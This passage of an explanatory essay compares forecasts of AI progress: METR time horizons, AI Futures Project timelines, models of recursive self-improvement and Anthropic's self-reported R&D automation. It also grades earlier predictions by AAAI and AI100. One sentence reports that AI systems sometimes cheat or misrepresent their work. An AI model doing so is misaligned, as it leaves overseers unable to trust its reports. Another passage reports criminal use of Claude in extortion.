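Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures human working time, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes, and it doesn't necessarily work for 16 hours on its own.

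A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. In May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute gave the same model's 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.84, and the model would complete roughly one in eight tasks that take a person a month. That calculation assumes the curve holds for tasks far longer than those METR had used.

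Forecasters extrapolate by counting doublings of a model's time horizon. A working month has about 167 hours, so a model with a horizon of 16 hours is log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings away from month-long tasks. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, but more recent data pointed to about four. Counting from May 2026, models would reach month-long tasks in about 14 months (July 2027) at the faster rate and about 24 months (May 2028) at the slower one. For an 80% success rate, the horizon starts at 3.1 hours, so month-long tasks are 5.7 doublings away, which would take 23 months at the faster rate.

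METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and a model that solves most of the longest tasks produces few failures. Models with horizons of 16 and 60 hours could therefore get nearly the same results.

METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses a new set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The length of the longest tasks is an estimate of how long people would need to finish them. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*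 (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they shorten the extrapolation considerably.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 4 months | About 14 months |
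| 16 hours | 3.4 | 7 months | About 24 months |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 2.1 | 3.6 months | About 7 months |
| 40 hours (a work week) | 2.1 | 7 months | About 14 months |

LEAP's experts expected the trend to slow. In spring 2026, when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is a doubling about every seven months. The median expert also predicted that the horizon would reach eight hours in 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two predictions imply a doubling time of more than two years from 2027 on. FRI's superforecasters predicted eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. METR's result for Mythos Preview, which came out before the survey closed, had already nearly reached the experts' prediction for the end of the year.

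Even a reliable trend in time horizons may be a poor guide to how well models do other work. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, and companies can train models on such problems by rewarding correct solutions. In the November update, METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of these tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

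Ramez Naam, a technology writer, goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI inside their own companies, where work is much messier. He found that the length of tasks AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. He concludes that forecasters should rely on data from real work now that some exists. His argument is strongest against reading a time horizon as the length of an ordinary job that AI can take over, but it is weaker as a forecast because the OpenAI data cover only four months and employees choose which tasks to hand to AI.

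### Models and scenarios

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combines trends like METR's with assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development. The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland said on episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk, that they wrote it because they knew of no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

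The AI 2027 story describes faster progress than the group's median forecast, though many readers took it for the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the co-authors, explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year can differ from the median. If someone gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance, 2029 a 15% chance and all later years together 40%, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. Others on the team expected slower progress, and the post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

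In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier calculations with a single model of AI progress. Its forecasts refer to four milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can take over AI research as a whole |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI can automate all white-collar work |
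| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model starts from effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Halving the computing power an algorithm needs for the same result counts the same as doubling the computing power available. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The group then projects how fast effective compute will grow as AI contributes a growing share of the research. The forecast depends heavily on how long a task an automated coder must be able to handle, and on how much AI helps before coding is fully automatic. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the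 old one, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

During 2026 the dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier but added two kinds of evidence to its model, AI companies' revenue and measurements of how much AI speeds up the companies' work.

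The group's forecasts changed most in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the update at length in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In April Kokotajlo expected AI to take over only coding by mid-2028, so he now expects a more capable AI, and expects it sooner.

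The forecasters named a report by METR as the biggest single reason for their new medians. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main estimate that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders therefore can't check the report and have to trust METR's judgment.

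The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend partly on METR's trend. The group calibrates its model with METR's time horizons and changed its medians because of METR's report, so if METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do in real research, the trend and the forecasts will both be wrong in the same direction. Mowshowitz, who is at least as worried about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the group's update but thinks people should have made much of this change months ago, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing similar progress. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility.

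A stated probability shows how surprised a forecaster should be by the outcome. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given the recent acceleration only about a 4% chance. That forecast would get a Brier score of (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. The miss was a good reason for him to reconsider his model, as he did, though a single miss doesn't show that he is a bad forecaster.

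The November forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The group also called for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies or governments follow that advice and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to score the forecast, because its assumption will not have held.

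## Where the assumptions differ

The AI Futures Project's call for a slowdown had a precedent. On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The signatories raised the possibility of people losing control of civilization.

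Two weeks later, 19 current and past leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz, published their own letter, *Working Together on Our Future with AI*. They listed concerns about errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They asked for more research and wide participation, but not for a pause.

Both groups were reacting to the same systems, but the first letter's signatories wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's risks were manageable before they built it. AAAI's leaders assumed that development would continue and asked how researchers, companies, governments and the public could guide it. However, Bart Selman, a past president of AAAI, signed the call for a pause, as did Stuart Russell.

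Five assumptions explain much of the disagreement between the professional societies and the safety-focused forecasters, though people within each group also disagree.

### A research agenda or an event

The societies mostly study a research agenda and its effects on society. AAAI's 2025 panel, for example, set out to identify "the trajectory of AI research in a structured way". The case for this approach is that researchers can choose what to work on and fix problems in systems people already use, but can't do much with a predicted date. In AAAI's 2009 interim report, Horvitz and Selman complained that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and difficulties of putting AI to use.

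Safety-focused forecasters ask when a particular event will happen and what will follow, because some precautions take years. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments would need to have emergency plans and legal safeguards ready beforehand. On this view, a 20-year research plan is incomplete if it leaves out a possible explosion.

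An intelligence explosion would be much harder to recognize than a pandemic. Chan and colleagues admit that it is "tricky" to say precisely what would count as one, and they think AI could surpass people in hacking or mathematics long before it does so generally. In that case, there may be no single date to forecast. Forecasters can partly address this by forecasting dates for several milestones, as the AI Futures Project does. The societies can't avoid dates altogether, because a funder choosing between two research projects needs to know how soon each result will matter.

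### Current methods or new ideas

AAAI's 2025 report gives technical reasons to doubt that scaling will produce AGI, as 76% of AAAI's respondents did. Henry Kautz explains that language models rebuild memories from scattered bits of information instead of retrieving them from a fixed store, which helps explain why they invent facts. He adds that most scientists are pessimistic about solving this soon. The chairs of the chapter on reasoning write that language models reason plausibly but with no guarantee of being correct. This matters most for long tasks. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

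Forecasters can expect AGI soon without believing that current methods can produce it directly. If current methods can produce a system that is good at AI research, that system can look for the missing ideas. Chan and colleagues count entirely new approaches to AI among the advances that automated research might bring. They cite an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. They also cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

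The same paper contains evidence for the other side. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days, and AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. After 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can still learn from their own attempts in programming and mathematics, where a computer checks the answer, but when an AI system designs a drug, the trial result may take months.

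Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI might become excellent at making training more efficient, for example, without finding out how a machine can learn quickly in an unfamiliar environment. But they also think a narrow system could find such a method by accident while trying to raise a test score. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system can find the missing ideas through many quick experiments.

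### Whether AI research can feed on itself

AAAI's 2009 panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen but never published its reasons. In September 2026, two groups of researchers examined the question in detail.

Chan and colleagues are a group of 22 that includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Horvitz. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better AI system for research almost immediately, while a better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

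The first step is to estimate how many AI systems a company could run as researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

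Millions of researchers would not produce progress in proportion to their number, because they would duplicate one another's work and run out of easy discoveries. Economists summarize this with r, the return to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Each doubling of quality therefore takes less time than the one before if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1.

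In the authors' model, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to

A^(λ − β), with r = λ/β.

Here λ describes how much additional researchers help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averaging earlier estimates for three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about nine doublings, or 17 months.

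The result is very sensitive to r. The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| Value of r | Length of each doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (average of the estimates) | 24% shorter than the last | About 17 months |
| 1 | Same as the last | About 40 months |
| 0.73 (low end for one subfield) | 21% longer than the last | About 8 years |

The estimates can't rule out the bottom row, because the 90% probability range for r extends below 1 in two of the three subfields. They also come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so better hardware may account for some of the progress attributed to research. That would make the estimates of r too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

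The model also leaves out everything that could slow even a very large workforce, such as the need for computing power to test ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. If the top row of the table continued forever, the model would reach infinite quality in about 19 months, which is impossible, as the authors acknowledge.

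Another limit is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasizes this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he finds that growth toward infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Suppose the first round takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long, but training a new model always takes at least three months. The rounds then last 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months, and so on, so only a finite number can happen by any given date. Progress could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger improvement than the last.

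Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or computing power. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the score by about 0.065 points. If each additional point makes research 15% more productive, the 1% gain in efficiency leads to 0.065 × 15, or about 1%, more research. Since they assume r is about 1, that extra research makes algorithms roughly another 1% more efficient. If each point raised productivity by more than 15%, progress would accelerate by itself.

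Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9% for each point that a model's score increases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which matches a 9% gain per point compounded over 16 points. At the threshold of 15% per point, they would have been more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

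The gap between 9% and 15% makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because 9% is an average over the whole period. If the fourfold gain had come entirely from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the 15% threshold. However, the paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would average only about 4% per point.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of Cunningham's paper and accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are approaching it. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But they reject I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, since new ideas might become too hard to find.

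They also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. If training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls to 50.5% of the original, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Further work on the cheaper process would save almost nothing, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other one.

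### What Anthropic measured

In the same month, Anthropic published figures on how much of its own research AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Work at this level made up 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

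The increase is large, but Anthropic measured it itself, partly by having AI read internal messages and documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. Automating 90% of the work would give a factor of 10, and 99% a factor of 100, so most of the speedup comes from automating the last few tasks. The work left to people is already slowing Anthropic down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the main delay is now human review, because Claude produces more code than people can check.

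People who worry about AI also disagree about how much a gain in productivity speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the roughly fourfold gain it observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a safety researcher doubted both numbers. He thought that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and that if staff really had become four times as productive, he would expect powerful AI much sooner than he did. METR's estimate, published in November, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, fits his fivefold figure better than Anthropic's fortyfold one, unless productivity had risen enormously since the spring.

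Outsiders can't settle the matter with the evidence they have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance, and that knowledge of automated research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues list the information they would need most, including how each company divides its research budget among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Those figures would improve the estimates of both optimists and skeptics.

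### Unlikely but severe outcomes

A panel that writes a joint report has good reason to call an event with a 5% chance "unlikely", but a reader who sees only that word may stop thinking about the event. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2025 METR report that used "plausible but unlikely" for even higher chances. The median expert in that study gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

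Safety-focused forecasters calculate the expected loss from an outcome by multiplying its chance of happening by the harm it would do.

| Harm from AI over 20 years | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in medical software | 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| A cyberattack that disables hospitals and power grids | 30% | 1 million | 300,000 |
| A catastrophe that kills one person in ten | 5% | 800 million | 40 million |

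The catastrophe is by far the least likely of the three harms, but it accounts for 99% of the expected deaths. The other two together would account for more only if the chance of catastrophe fell below about 1 in 2,000. Even if two panels agreed on every number in the table, one that ranked the harms by likelihood would put the catastrophe last, and one that ranked them by expected deaths would put it first.

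The best objection is that nobody knows whether the 5% is right. It is the least reliable number in the calculation, and the result depends almost entirely on it, so the calculation is less precise than it looks. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but AI has never taken control of a civilization, and no forecaster has a record of predicting such events. A person who says 5% might have said 0.05% if the question had been worded differently. The expected deaths from the catastrophe would then fall to 400,000, about as many as from the other two harms.

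The method can also produce absurd recommendations. If a catastrophe would prevent a million billion future people from living, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it means an expected loss of a million lives. Anyone who can imagine a terrible enough disaster could then demand most of the world's attention for it. Imagined benefits cause the same problem in reverse, since delaying AI might also delay a cure that would save millions.

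Uncertainty about a probability doesn't make it small. Someone who thinks 5% and 0.05% are equally likely to be correct should use the average, about 2.5%, and the catastrophe would still dominate the table. Leaving the risk out of a plan amounts to assigning it a probability close to zero. A one-in-a-billion guess with no mechanism behind it deserves much less weight than a risk for which researchers can describe the steps and have observed some of them.

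Knowing that an expected loss is large isn't enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on how much the work would reduce that loss. A $1 billion research program that reduced the chance of the catastrophe from 5% to 4.9% would save 800,000 expected lives, more than completely preventing the other two harms would. If the program had no effect on the chance, it would save nobody, and the money would do more good in hospitals. This is the best defense of the societies' preference for problems that researchers already know how to work on.

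Chan and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by giving no probability for an intelligence explosion. They argue that the possibility is serious enough to justify closer attention, and their first request is that companies report what their AI systems do in research. Gathering information imposes a relatively small burden and is useful even if the chance is 0.05%. A long halt to AI development would impose a far larger burden, so the case for one depends much more on the actual probability.

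### Who counts as an expert

The societies mostly treat AI researchers as the experts on AI's future, and they tend to choose senior ones for their panels. Senior researchers know from experience why systems fail and which announcements to distrust. Safety-focused forecasters also consult economists, specialists in measuring AI, and people with good forecasting records. They argue that building a technology and predicting its arrival are different skills. A researcher who has spent thirty years on robot vision may know little about how fast companies will buy computers.

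Both groups have interests that could affect their judgment. Academic researchers benefit if scaling leaves important problems unsolved, while organizations that study catastrophic risk would find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying about it.

Selection may matter more than money. People who think AI risk is negligible seldom make a career of studying it. Suppose 10,000 people read the arguments and 5% of them become alarmed. If half of the alarmed take jobs in AI safety, but only 0.5% of the others do, the field will have 250 alarmed members and about 48 others. About 84% of its specialists will then be alarmed, compared with 5% of everyone who read the arguments. Similarly, people who find AI unpromising seldom become AI researchers. The number of worried safety specialists or hopeful AI researchers is therefore weak evidence about AI, though this doesn't show that either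 group is wrong.

Interests and selection don't determine every result. Cunningham works at METR, which supported his paper financially, and Constellation, a Berkeley center where many AI safety researchers work, hosted the project. Yet he and his co-authors reached a relatively unalarming conclusion, that AI was not yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration.

Employees of AI companies are harder to classify. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed the September paper in a personal capacity. They can see evidence that outsiders can't, but their employers may benefit if customers and investors believe that AI will soon become enormously powerful. New rules could also be easier for large companies to follow than for small competitors. But the paper asks governments to consider placing auditors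 inside these companies and limiting how quickly their systems improve, both of which could cost the companies a great deal.

The two groups share more members than a comparison between them suggests. Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, 2009 panel members with leading roles in AI100, are among the September paper's authors, as is Bengio, who contributed to AAAI's 2025 report. Chan and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of risks led by Bengio. Its many authors include Conitzer, Dietterich, Kitano and Russell, who were all on AAAI's 2025 panel.

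Some views have also converged. Some members of the 2009 panel had wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Seventeen years later, Horvitz helped write a paper that defines the term, distinguishes software-driven explosions from hardware-driven ones, and considers what evidence would show that one was coming. The 2026 AI100 panel likewise said that risks once seen as science fiction are now emerging. Members of both groups want better ways to measure and verify what AI systems do.

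Forecasts of timing still differ widely. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while many surveyed researchers give median years for human-level AI in the 2040s or later. Not all of the best-known researchers are alarmed. Yann LeCun, often called a "godfather" of modern AI along with Hinton and Bengio, did not co-write the September paper.

People no longer divide over a slowdown as they did in 2023. The Decoder reports that Anthropic now wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work so that society and safety research can catch up. According to The Next Web, the company thinks a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, so it wants a system that lets laboratories in several countries verify that the others have stopped too. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*,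 reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argued that companies would set a safe pace on their own.

Horvitz did not ask for a pause when he signed the letter from AAAI's leaders in 2023. In the paper he co-wrote in 2026, he and his colleagues want governments to consider preparing ways to pause particular AI research projects in data centers. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow down every company except one it favored.

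## How earlier statements have held up

Some of the statements that both the societies and the safety-focused forecasters have made about AI's future are now old enough to check. AAAI's first panel reported seventeen years ago, and the AI100 panel of 2016 looked ahead to 2030, which is only about three years away.

### A fair test

A grader should begin with the original wording, because people tend to remember a prediction as closer to the outcome than it was. The grader then checks whether the statement can be tested, which requires a date and some way of recognizing the event, and then names the evidence and gives a verdict. "Not yet decidable" must be a possible verdict, since a forecast for 2039 can't be judged right or wrong in 2026. Some statements will never become decidable, because they contain a phrase such as "far from" without indicating how far.

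Statements also deserve less credit when they were unlikely to be wrong. Horvitz and Selman's expectation of "numerous innovations" over several decades has come true so far, but it was a safe prediction in 2009.

The table shows the results of this test for some of the bolder or more specific statements in the societies' documents. The statements were not chosen at random, so the number that proved right or wrong is weak evidence of how accurate the documents are as a whole.

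| Document | Statement | Can anyone check it? | Evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | "Overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion | No date or probability | AI speeds up AI research, but researchers disagree about how much | Not yet decidable |
| AAAI panel, 2009 | AI "might one day" study victims and then attack them | Only loosely, since "might" can hardly fail | Criminals have used AI this way | Justified warning |
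| AI100, 2016 | Self-driving transport will "soon be commonplace" | Partly; the report looks ahead to 2030 | Driverless taxis operate in some cities | "Soon" was too early; 2030 is open |
| AI100, 2016 | Expensive hardware will keep robots to narrow jobs | Roughly | Robots fail at most household tasks | Correct so far |
| AI100, 2016 | AI is not an "imminent threat" to humankind | Roughly, from the word "imminent" | No such catastrophe in ten years | Correct, but for a doubtful reason |
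| Roadmap, 2019 | AI will still be "far from" general intelligence after 20 years | In 2039, if someone defines "far" | Systems have become much more general | Not yet decidable |
| Roadmap, 2019 | By 2025, use of a system accounts for 20% of its maintenance | It has a date but no way of counting | Depends on what counts as maintenance | Undecidable as worded |
| Roadmap, 2019 | Without basic research, industrial AI will "bring limited innovations" | Roughly | Companies developed the leading chatbots and coding agents | Too pessimistic |
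| AI100, 2021 | Fully general AI is still far off | No date or definition | ChatGPT appeared 14 months later, but AI remains uneven | Undecidable as worded |
| AI100, 2021 | AI will struggle to acquire common sense | Only with an agreed test | Chatbots handle many everyday questions | Mostly wrong |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | Scaling is unlikely to produce AGI (76%) | Only once AGI exists, and perhaps not even then | Test scores have risen steeply | Not yet decidable |

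Of the 2009 panel's statements, the warning about AI-assisted crime in AAAI's interim report has held up best. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist who had used its Claude model against at least 17 organizations. The extortionist used Claude to help break into their networks, analyze stolen financial records to set ransom demands, and write threats tailored to each victim. The panelists had recommended defensive research about 16 years earlier, before any such case existed.

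The AI100 panel of 2016 was too optimistic about cars. It expected self-driving transport "soon" and cited another report's prediction that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020. Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October of that year, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The forecast for 2030 could still come true in some cities, but not if "commonplace" means that most cars drive themselves, because people keep cars for many years.

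Gil and Selman's 2019 roadmap underestimated what companies would achieve. It predicted that innovation would be limited until someone answered the foundational questions it raised. Nobody has yet answered them, but the 2026 AI100 panel credits AI with transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries. In the roadmap's defense, industry built on decades of public research.

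In these examples, the experts expected a machine in the physical world too early and software that works with language too late. One reason may be that the machine has to be much more reliable. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a car that made a fatal mistake once every million miles would be about 80 times as deadly as human drivers, even though it drove well almost all the time. A chatbot can be useful even if it makes a mistake every few minutes, because its user can notice the mistake and ask again. Researchers who judge progress by how often a system fails will therefore tend to underrate products that are useful despite their failures.

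### AI100's review of its 2021 report

AI100 asked its 2026 panel to compare events since 2021 with the earlier panel's assessments. The 2026 panel's overall conclusion was that "few people predicted where AI would be today, even five years ago", according to the list of takeaways that Smith reproduces. Wooldridge, quoted by Constantin, said that powerful general-purpose AI tools were "a point of speculation" in 2021 and have since become an everyday reality for millions of people.

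According to *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, an article in the Vietnamese student newspaper SVVN, the 2021 report predicted that AI would have difficulty developing common-sense reasoning, but language models such as ChatGPT proved this wrong.

Whether the prediction was wrong depends on how common sense is tested. Selman's sentence about the ball and the Styrofoam table is a Winograd schema, a kind of puzzle that researchers proposed as a test of common sense because solving it seemed to require knowing how the world works. In 2019, language models specially trained on such puzzles got more than 90% right. By that test, the prediction was already wrong when the report came out. But several AI researchers, including Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, argued that a system could solve the puzzles without having common sense. By their stricter standard the question remained open, though they needed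 a better test. "Mostly wrong" is still a reasonable verdict, because people now rely on chatbots for many everyday questions that would once have seemed to need common sense.

SVVN also quotes Wooldridge as saying that nobody foresaw the success of large language models or how quickly the technology would spread. The panel's wording, "few people", is more accurate. In August 2021, a month before the second AI100 report, Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". He assesses it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had expected language models to keep growing and to cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and large numbers of people to talk to chatbots for fun. He was too cautious in places. He thought AI would match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already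 playing at a strong human level in 2022.

One accurate essay is weak evidence that its author could forecast better than 17 professors and researchers, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember the ones whose forecasts held up. But the essay shows that someone could reach roughly the right conclusion from public information, so it matters why most insiders didn't.

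When Stanford HAI announced Wooldridge's talk, it asked why insiders had underestimated "how far scaling the transformer would go". The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and nearly all large language models use it.

One likely reason is that the evidence of the time predicted the wrong quantity. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Roughly,

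error ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the computing power used in training. A hundredfold increase in C therefore multiplies the error by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79. A specialist who accepted this formula in 2021 could work out that a hundredfold increase would reduce the error by about a fifth. The formula didn't show whether a model with a fifth less error could write a working program or pass a law exam, and a fifth doesn't sound like a revolution.

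The specialist would also have had to predict that companies would pay for the increase, and the researchers who knew most about neural networks had no special insight into that business decision.

Experience may have made forecasting worse. The caution that Conitzer and Russell traced to the AI winters was a sensible lesson from the failures of the 1970s and 1980s, but it becomes a handicap if people apply it to every bold claim without asking whether the evidence has improved. By 2021, researchers had a formula that had held over many orders of magnitude.

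One of the standing questions the committee gave the 2021 panel was whether general methods win in the long run over methods that copy human ways of thinking, so ignorance of the issue can't be the explanation.

### Test scores since the 76% result

In March 2025, AAAI reported that 76% of survey respondents doubted that scaling up current AI approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Since then, AI systems have improved greatly on two tests designed to be very hard for them.

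| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with colored grids. A few examples show how one grid turns into another, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. OpenAI reported the 95.0% figure for its own technology, so it deserves a little less trust than a score from the foundation.

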